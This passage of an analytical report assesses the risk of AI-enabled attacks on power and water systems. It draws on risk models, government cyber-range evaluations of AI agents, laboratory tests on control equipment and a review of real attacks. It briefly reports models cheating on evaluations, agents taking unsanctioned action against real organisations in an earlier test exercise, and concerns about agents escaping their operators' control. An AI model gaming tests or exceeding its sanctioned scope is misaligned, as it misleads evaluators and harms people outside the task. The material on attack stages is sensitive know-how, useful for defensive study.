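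In both models, AI of late 2025 raises the expected yearly loss above the baseline, and saturated AI raises it further. The number of groups that attack large utilities grows relative to the number that attack small ones, especially at the saturated level, but successful attacks per year increase less at the large utility. If that is right, AI would lead more attackers to try large utilities without a matching improvement in their ability to succeed. The language model's written rationale for the large utility was that AI of late 2025 could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to saturate the tests probably could.

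The team shows the size of these increases only on charts and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The ransomware model gives an idea of how wide the ranges are, and the team also prints the language model's estimates for it. The ransomware baseline is ten gangs, with a 60 per cent chance of getting into the network.

| Ransomware model: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) | AI of late 2025 | Saturated AI |
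|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of getting in | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |

The ranges are far wider than the changes they are supposed to measure.

The language model's estimates may also be too low. In the ransomware risk model, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The language model also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline allowed for a few very high values, dropping them lowered the average even if the best guess stayed the same. The team thinks this partly explains an odd result in two other risk models, in which late-2025 AI appears to reduce the risk.

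Other simplifications push the estimates up. The team assumes that attackers can get around every safeguard on an AI model and that defenders don't improve. The second assumption may be close to true for small utilities, which SaferAI expects to adopt AI more slowly than attackers do.

Another problem is that the team's "state of the art" dates from October 2025, before AI got better at writing exploits, as Halstead and Righetti describe. The saturated level is probably a better guide to today's AI, but the human experts were least certain about that level.

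Rare disasters are even harder to include. In the invented example, suppose that one success in 100 set off a cascading blackout costing $10 billion. The average damage per success would rise from $500 million to about $600 million. If one success in ten did so, the average would be $1.45 billion. The true share depends on how grids fail, which hacking tests don't measure. The team acknowledges that asking people for averages is a poor way to capture such events.

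The models also leave out weaker attackers on utilities, because the team dropped combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. If a group has never been able to attempt an attack, its baseline is zero, and multiplying that baseline still gives zero. So the models can't show whether AI would bring new kinds of attackers to the power grid, which is one of the main fears about AI.

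### What former officials expect

In February 2026, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Several pointed to water and electricity, but the answers published in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) differ greatly on the scale of the attack. Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, compared it to several nuclear bombs and worried that it could also disable backup systems. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or one industry, because it would make no sense for attackers to use up their best resources on everything at once. He thought "the big one" could be a blackout in a major city or several cities in the Midwest. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was most worried about hospitals.

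Mandia's version is fairly close to SaferAI's larger utility model. Panetta's would require attackers to stop a whole country from recovering, which GovAI's analysis suggests is the hardest part. The published remarks don't explain how AI would make that possible.

Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy" rather than a dramatic new kind of attack. Her view fits the arithmetic above, in which modest gains at ordinary steps multiply. It also fits an argument about water systems by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Most water plants serve too few people to be worth a skilled hacker's time, but AI can attack many of them in parallel. The language model's estimates may have understated this effect, since the number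 of attempts per group was not the largest cause of added risk in any of the nine models.

Easterly also described a type of attack that SaferAI's models omit because they include AI only as the attacker's tool. Attackers could feed misleading data to companies' autonomous systems, which would then do harm while working exactly as designed. Easterly recommended building AI systems more securely and keeping humans in charge of them, rather than slowing AI down.

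Axios' *The Big One* reports that the experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said that states know the United States might retaliate by means other than hacking, and he worried more about an AI agent that its operators could no longer control. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, feared that AI would make leaders too confident in its output and more willing to act. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or in five.

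Former officials may know things that SaferAI's team could not look up, such as how many foreign units are preparing to attack utilities and what would make them go ahead. These are matters for intelligence agencies, and public data on them are especially thin. But readers can't check what the officials know, and seven people who spent much of their careers on security threats are not a neutral sample. None of them estimated the probability of a blackout of a stated size.

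### Judging something that has never happened

Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether they were right, but people estimating the risk of AI-enabled blackouts get no such feedback. The lack of past cases is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If hackers had an 11 per cent chance every year of causing a blackout of a certain size, there would still be about a 5 per cent probability of seeing none in 25 years (0.89 to the power of 25). A 25-year record with no such blackouts would be compatible with Tomes's 0.1 to 1 per cent, but also with 5 per cent. If AI is changing the odds, the record is an even weaker guide to the current risk.

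The best argument for breaking an attack into steps is that experts have more information to work from when the question is narrower, such as how often intruders get past a particular defence. Even so, the quality of judgement varied among SaferAI's nine specialists. Experts whose answers are far from everyone else's have reason to give a wide range, but only some of the nine did so consistently, and others hardly did it at all. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

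A commenter on SaferAI's post argues that it would be better to show experts a new AI model and ask directly how much damage it would do in a year, and adds that the number of attacks may not rise proportionally. Halstead and Righetti asked more direct questions of this kind about computer worms. Their respondents' median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled when asked to assume that AI able to write the necessary exploits was widely available. The group of respondents was also small, and a worm needs far less coordination than an attack on a grid.

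Direct answers may well be more accurate, but they are harder to dispute in detail, whereas two people who disagree about SaferAI's total can find the step on which they differ. SaferAI compares its work to the first systematic estimate of the risk of nuclear accidents, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975 and partly rejected in 1979. The numbers were contested, but the study had identified seemingly minor events as the main source of danger, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with events of that kind. The comparison makes cyber models look somewhat better than they are, because engineers can count how often valves and pumps fail, while attackers change their behaviour when defences improve. SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incidents.

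### The companies' warning of August 2026

A prediction about common attacks is easier to check, and more than 100 organisations made one on 27 August 2026. They signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". OODA Loop's *We have a limited window* counted 116 signatories that day, and the number later passed 150. The signatories ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, governments to pay for the defence of essential services that can't afford it, and AI companies to provide funding, training and access to their models. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, pointed out that the signatories made no commitments themselves and set no deadlines.

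Many of the signatories would profit if governments and companies took the letter's advice. OpenAI led the effort, and SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Google among the signatories, along with security companies such as CrowdStrike and Check Point. The letter recommends more spending on security and wider use of "cyber-capable AI", which these companies sell. It proposes no limit on training or releasing more capable models. AI developers also have a reason to say the danger will come from models "around the world", since OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer.

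The warning could still be right. AI developers see what their next models can do before anyone else, and a company that draws attention to the dangers of its own product risks stricter regulation. CADE's *Major technology companies call for global push to strengthen cyber defence* names Mastercard and Visa among the signatories, and both have much to lose from successful attacks. The prediction is also fairly modest. The signatories say hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet are at risk, but they don't mention power grids or forecast a national blackout.

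## Tests of AI models on simulated networks and control systems

How soon the letter's prediction comes true depends partly on how well AI models can carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its most demanding tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks while researchers measure how far it gets. Two of these ranges, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, imitate office networks, and another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

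### An office network in 32 steps

In The Last Ones, an AI agent starts with access to a company's network and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The steps require different skills, and the agent has to use what it learned on one machine to get into the next. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model condenses the record of earlier work as the run goes on.

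AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the earliest, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from the end of the period, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 and 14 hours for all 32, so the last ten would take about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the earlier ones.

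Progress was much faster in the spring of 2026.

| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, released August 2024 | 1.7 steps on average with 10 million tokens | No figure published |
| Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average for the newest models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested April 2026 | 22 steps on average, finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
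| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | No figure published |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which puts the human expert's time at 20 hours instead of 14. Its average run got as far as the best run in the earlier paper. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

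Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so these results can't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than either version of Mythos Preview.

AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, and it knows or estimates how long each would take a human expert. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated that the doubling took eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed 16-minute tasks at that level of reliability. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take eight hours or more, every time, so AISI could no longer say how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

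### What a bigger token budget buys

A model also gets further if it can work for longer. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The relationship is log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps, which was about six for Opus 4.6.

The person running the model needs no extra skill for this, only a small amount of money. AISI's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, cost about $2.30 per million tokens, so a run of 100 million tokens costs about $230.

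If the trend line held beyond the budgets that AISI tried, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times as many tokens to complete all 32 steps, at a cost of very roughly $100,000. The professional gangs in SaferAI's models could afford that, but amateurs couldn't. However, Mythos Preview finished the range within 100 million tokens about two months after Opus 4.6 came out. Better models have so far mattered more than bigger budgets. Either way, an attack uses so little computing power that it would be hard to stop with controls on compute.

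Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, as long as nobody reacts to the failures. AISI acknowledges that the ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. On a real network, a clumsy first attempt might lead the owner to lock the attacker out before a second.

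Success counts can also include runs in which the model cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test has not necessarily shown the skill the test was meant to measure, and researchers have to read the record of the run to find out whether this happened.

### An industrial control system in seven steps

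Cooling Tower is the AISI range that most resembles a power or water company. In the first paper, only the newest models reliably completed any of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range in April. AISI warned against taking this as evidence that control systems are harder for AI. The model had got stuck on the range's IT sections, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with operational technology (OT).

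In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through both the office part and the control part of a small simulated plant without human help. AISI describes both of its ranges at that time as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has access, and says the results don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

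### Zero Energy and its caveats

AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. It simulates the IT network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Despite its name, the range does not simulate a power company.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest public account of the range's design outside AISI's own report. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The agent's task was to gain administrative control of the research section. Unlike in The Last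 Ones, AISI planted no route for the attacker.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it completed. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a technical fault unrelated to the model ended the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in many headlines is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

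AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved it the first time AISI used the range. AISI's staff know these models as well as almost anyone outside the AI companies, so their mistake is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of what the next models won't be able to do.

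Results on shorter tests make the jump from no successes to success in every attempt less surprising. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave two of the same models exercises that each test a single skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's paper, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent. In vulnerability research and exploitation, they scored 100 and 85 per cent respectively. These modest gaps add up in a long attack. An agent that gets each step right 94 per cent of the time, and can't retry, has a 16 per cent chance of completing 30 steps in a row. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the chance is 74 per cent. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative.

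Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52 per cent on exercises in that skill against 51 per cent. Zero Energy did little to test this ability, because no human or AI security team was watching the network or responding to what the model did. Irregular adds that GPT-6 Astra did not manage to attack fully hardened targets. AISI also describes its range as hardened, but the term has no fixed meaning, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. In Zero Energy, AISI had turned off some of Windows' stronger protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

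AISI's setup error also helped the models. They were supposed to start with a network connection but no login details and work their way in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems straight away. In effect, AISI tested what a model can do after somebody has already broken in. It plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI also gave the models no internet access, which was sensible given that agents in one of its earlier exercises had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

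AISI had also disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public versions of the models from helping with attacks. This protection may not last, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and AISI reported in July that such models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models with skills comparable to the Astra models during 2027. AISI was more cautious in July. It found that the gap had narrowed since 2025 but could not say whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

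Other conditions made the test harder than real life. The models worked without human guidance, and AISI thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. Unlike most networks, the test network had no old equipment and no real users to make mistakes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said it may be more secure than many live company networks. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but did not take the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team.

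### Why office skills transfer only partly

Haigh's judgement also applies to a power company's office network, which is like any other company's, but the control network behind it is different. In their August 2026 review of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues contrast the conditions that AI-security research often assumes, such as controlled test environments, with those that operators face. Real plants run continuously and allow little time for testing. They mix old and new equipment, their operators see only part of what is going on, and some actions are safe only at the right moment. The review is mainly about defending such plants and using AI in them, but the same conditions also distinguish them from a simulated office network.

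An agent attacking an office network usually finds out at once whether a step has worked, for example by checking whether it can read a file. At a waterworks, it might send a valid command to a pump and see nothing change for an hour, because the tank is large or because a safety system has overruled the command. The sensor readings show only part of the process, so the agent has to work out the rest from what it knows about how that plant behaves. It also can't reset a real plant and try again, as researchers can with a simulation.

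An intruder who controls a device may still be unable to cause an outage. Grids keep spare capacity, so opening one circuit breaker will usually not cut off a city. To cut off a city, the intruder would have to know which combination of failures the grid could not survive that day.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports the view of the Russian security company Kaspersky that attackers mostly lack this kind of knowledge. Kaspersky thinks the barrier will weaken, because industrial companies are putting their operational technology (OT) problems to public AI models and attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. That would require developers to train models on those conversations, or someone to steal the conversations. Training on textbooks and manuals already gives models a good deal of general engineering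 knowledge, so the details of individual sites are probably scarcer.

Some of the differences help attackers. Old controllers may accept commands from anyone who can reach them, and a utility can't switch off a plant as easily as an office can disconnect a laptop. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected traffic. Even a failed attack might therefore interrupt a service. An AI agent that understood nothing about a plant could still do damage by accident, though it would be unlikely to cause a large outage on purpose.

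### Real equipment in a laboratory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, has tested models on physical control equipment. It built an isolated copy of a factory network in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The models reached all eight goals the firm set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

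Booz Allen's staff gave the models the boundaries of the network and some general directions, but no engineering documents. The models mostly did things that a skilled engineer could have done, and their main advantage was speed. In a single run, they did work that would normally take several specialists days. This supports the view that AI can replace some specialist labour in operational technology as well as in offices, at least for finding and operating devices.

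Booz Allen describes the findings as preliminary and has not named the two models it used, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). As a consulting firm that advises on security, it also has something to gain from an alarming result. The models had to stop for human approval before they exploited any weakness or moved anything, so a person could have caught their worst mistakes. Firewalls and other defences slowed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a switch set to local control kept a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another way, but these simple measures gain time, which a defender with a 16-minute warning badly needs.

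Moving a robotic arm in a laboratory is also much easier than cutting off a region's electricity. On a power grid, neighbouring equipment can take over the load of a part that fails, and operators can do its job by hand.

### Planning an attack and carrying it out

The security company Frenos tested a narrower skill by asking ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, including those that monitor water treatment. Sabin reported the study on 21 October 2026. The 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

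| Models | Complete plans judged successful |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Better of two foreign open-weight models | 36.2% |
| Better of two American open-weight models | 5.2% |

The 90 per cent figure quoted in headlines therefore applies to three of the ten models. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so nobody can compare its results with AISI's. The gap between the two groups of frontier models is also hard to explain. The weaker group may have been less capable, or it may have included models that refused to help with some tasks, which would reflect their safeguards rather than their skill.

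Frenos gave each model information about the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would work, and the researchers then used a simulation to check whether the plan would reach the goal, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. They did 576 simulated runs for 2,520 plans, so they presumably did not simulate every plan separately.

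The Frenos study leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Tomes expected the need for private information about plants to hold weaker attackers back, but Frenos supplied that information in advance, along with the starting access. Frenos itself says the study doesn't show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Some plans skipped essential steps or relied on access the attacker didn't have. An experienced engineer might spot such errors, but a novice would probably discover them only when the attack failed.

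A model whose plans work only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker. Frenos distinguishes coverage, the share of attack routes that a model solves at least once, from consistency, the share of attempts that succeed. If the better foreign open-weight model's failures were random, it would produce at least one good plan about 74 per cent of the time when given three tries at each plan. If it always failed on the same routes, extra tries wouldn't help. Either way, the attacker would need a way to tell the good plans from the bad ones. Frenos had a simulator for that. An attacker without one would have to test the plans on the real plant, where a failure might alert the operators.

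Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject. In a February press release, Frenos (2026) promoted its platform for simulating attacks on industrial networks, which uses an AI agent to look for routes through a digital copy of a customer's system. The study tested a very similar skill. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Frenos disclosed several of the study's limits. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas also told reporters that the models had worked with a fairly simple setup and might have done better with more sophisticated tools.

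### From a test network to a real utility

The tests cover the stages of an attack on a utility very unevenly. In AISI's published ranges, models start with access to the network, so the tests measure little of the initial break-in. They give strong evidence that models can take over the rest of a small office network that no one is monitoring. The evidence that models can cross into the control network comes from three successes on Cooling Tower, a simulated system, and from Booz Allen's laboratory, where models did it on real equipment with human approval. There is very little evidence that models can understand a process well enough to cause an outage, since Frenos gave its models most of what they needed to know.

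The results probably apply best to small utilities. A town's water company may have a simple control system and no one watching its network at night, so it resembles AISI's undefended ranges more than a large transmission operator does. An agent that got in might stop pumps or change settings, but the disruption would usually be local. A large grid operator is more likely to have a security team, so the models' middling scores on evasion matter more there.

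Utilities will also find some of the official advice hard to carry out. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to patch weaknesses within hours instead of days. An office might manage that, but a plant may have to wait weeks for a planned stoppage. A plant can more easily follow the NCSC's advice to take internet-facing systems offline if the owner can't patch or monitor them, because a controller can keep running a pump without an internet connection.

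None of the tests measured the coordination that the largest blackout scenarios require. AISI, Booz Allen and Frenos each measured success against one simulated network or plant at a time. Twelve successes in 12 separate runs of Zero Energy provide almost no evidence about whether 100 agents could stay unnoticed in 100 utilities for months.

AISI says it is adding active defences to its new ranges, which would fill one of the larger gaps in these tests. To learn whether an AI model could cause a blackout, researchers would also need to connect a simulated control network to a realistic grid simulation, with relays that trip, lines that overload and operators who phone the power station when a reading looks wrong.

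## Recorded attacks on power and water systems

Hackers have already attacked working power grids, mainly in Ukraine. The blackouts they caused before 2026 were much smaller than the 2003 blackout caused by overgrown trees, and operators usually restored power within hours. In 2026, attacks on water and energy companies became much more common, and investigators found signs that attackers had used AI to prepare for some of them.

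| Attack | Who lost service | Duration | Preparation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | At least six months | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand | Just over an hour | Probably months | Staff switched to manual control |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | No public figure | No public figure | About four months | No public account |
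| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | No loss of public services | Two plant shutdowns | About three years | Engineers removed the malicious software |
| Chinese access to US networks | Nobody so far | No outage | At least five years in some networks | Owners remove intruders they find |
| British generator, July 2026 | No customers, as far as anyone has reported | 4 days | Unknown | Staff restored the plant |
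| US water systems, from July 2026 | Some towns; no public total | No public figure | Months | Manual operation where possible |

### Ukraine and Saudi Arabia

In 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and jammed telephone lines to slow the response. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which was possible because the intruders hadn't damaged the heavy equipment. Two months later, the companies still lacked some of their normal remote controls.

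The same group, which Western governments identify as a unit of Russian military intelligence, struck a transmission substation near Kyiv a year later. This time its software could operate the breakers by itself. The outage cut a fifth of the city's demand. If that left a fifth of its people without power, the total was about 0.7 million person-hours, compared with at most 3.4 million in 2015. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, so that equipment would be damaged when operators restored the power, but that part of the attack failed.

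Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempt in April 2022, which an official said could have cut power to two million people. The group caused an outage that October, on a day when Russian missiles were hitting the grid. The security company Mandiant traced the intrusion to about June. It estimated that the attackers had needed as little as two months to develop the part of the attack aimed at the control system, so skilled attackers were already getting faster before AI could help them much.

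The Saudi attack, known as Triton, targeted a plant's safety system. According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, the attack could have led to a major accident if the malware had not unexpectedly shut the plant down. Despite having been in the company's networks for about three years, the attackers made a mistake that exposed them.

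On 29 December 2025, hackers disrupted communications at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and tried to sabotage a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The farms kept generating electricity and the homes did not lose heating. Polish officials blamed Russia.

### Access held for later

In February 2024, US agencies warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. These companies held little worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict. The intruders stayed in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days.

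Most of this access was to office networks, though the agencies thought the group could already have reached control systems in some cases. In March 2026, Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell that hackers had probably already got into the office networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting to act at a time they chose. He worried most about grids that serve military bases, because small rural utilities with a single IT employee run some of those grids.

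The Chinese case is mixed evidence on whether attackers could secretly prepare a large attack. Intruders can evidently remain in some utilities for years. But once investigators recognised the group at a few victims, the agencies published its methods and told other organisations what to look for.

### Britain, the United States and France in 2026

The 2026 attacks took place during a war that began in February, in which the United States and Israel fought Iran. By April, the US Environmental Protection Agency and its partners were warning that Iranian-affiliated hackers had disrupted control equipment at American water systems (EPA, 2026).

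In July, hackers shut down a power plant in Britain for four days. The Sunday Telegraph broke the story and reported the link to Iran. The energy department confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said there had been no risk to the wider system, but did not name a culprit in its statement (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). Losing the plant affected the British grid no more than a routine breakdown would. The government still briefed the heads of energy companies about the attack (The National, *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant*, 2026). Officials have kept the site secret and say that it does not count as critical infrastructure (UNN, *Iranian hackers disabled an energy facility in the United Kingdom*).

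Between 27 and 30 July, water companies in at least seven American states reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's official notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Attackers reached controllers over the internet and locked the operators out. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. How badly a utility was affected depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation.

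Cyberattacks affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone, according to Turan (2026) in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*. By 4 August, attacks had hit water systems in at least 12 states. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment, though some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Musheno (2026) writes in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* that the attacks were months in the making.

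Iran was the prime suspect, but US officials had not confirmed its involvement, and investigators were also considering whether someone else had made the attacks look Iranian. On 30 November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tied the British and American attacks to CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The hackers had tampered with controllers' safety functions and weakened alarms, according to YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026). The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) adds that the group had gone from targeting one manufacturer's equipment to targeting several manufacturers' equipment.

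The most destructive of these campaigns hit shops. On the night of 11 to 12 October, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 sites in France, causing losses in the tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). Some freezers went from minus 27 degrees Celsius to over 50. Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές* cites a Le Monde count of at least 15 fires and says intruders also raised the temperature settings on coolers holding blood products. France formally accused the Revolutionary Guards on 9 November. Iran's ambassador denied the accusation, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*.

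Seven hundred sites is more than the dozens or hundreds of targets that a national blackout would require, so the French case weakens the argument that attackers can't coordinate on that scale. If hundreds of sites have similar controllers exposed to the internet, an attacker needs to work out the attack only once. The FBI and EPA noticed a similar weakness at water companies, where outside contractors had given several customers the same vulnerable setup. Reusing one attack would work less well against large power plants and substations, which differ more. A cascading blackout also depends on the right combination of failures, whereas each overheated freezer does its damage independently.

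### The part AI played

Nobody has published evidence that AI played a part in the British shutdown. In August, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that even the type of plant and the devices involved were unknown. The FBI and EPA notice on the water attacks doesn't mention AI.

The strongest official evidence is of preparations for attacks. On 19 August, five US agencies warned in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers had used AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens industrial controllers and had disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies judged that the attackers, whom they did not identify, were studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They also judged that AI had "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. The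 Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

Sabin's August article connects this warning to the attacks on water systems, although as of 30 July the FBI had seen those attacks only on another manufacturer's controllers. The warning is good evidence that somebody is using AI to prepare attacks on infrastructure, but it doesn't show that AI helped cut any town's water pressure.

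In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that members of the Iranian group had used to research industrial equipment and develop scripts. The security company Recorded Future has since found signs that the group built access to several AI models into its own servers, which also communicated with servers hosting Anthropic's Claude (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). Recorded Future has not independently tied the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or established whether AI played a role in them. An Israeli incident-response specialist told the broadcaster NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly.

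In an experiment, the security company Claroty used AI to recreate six months of manual research on the same brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. That is about 2,000 times faster, if one person had worked on the original full time. Recreating known results is easier than finding them for the first time, and studying equipment is only part of an attack. Still, attackers used to have to buy a device or read its manuals before they could do much with it, so AI removes some of the work that kept less skilled groups away.

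Even so, Claroty's Sean Tufts told Sabin that geopolitics was increasing attacks on industrial equipment more than AI was. The attacks became more frequent after a war began, which is consistent with his view.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

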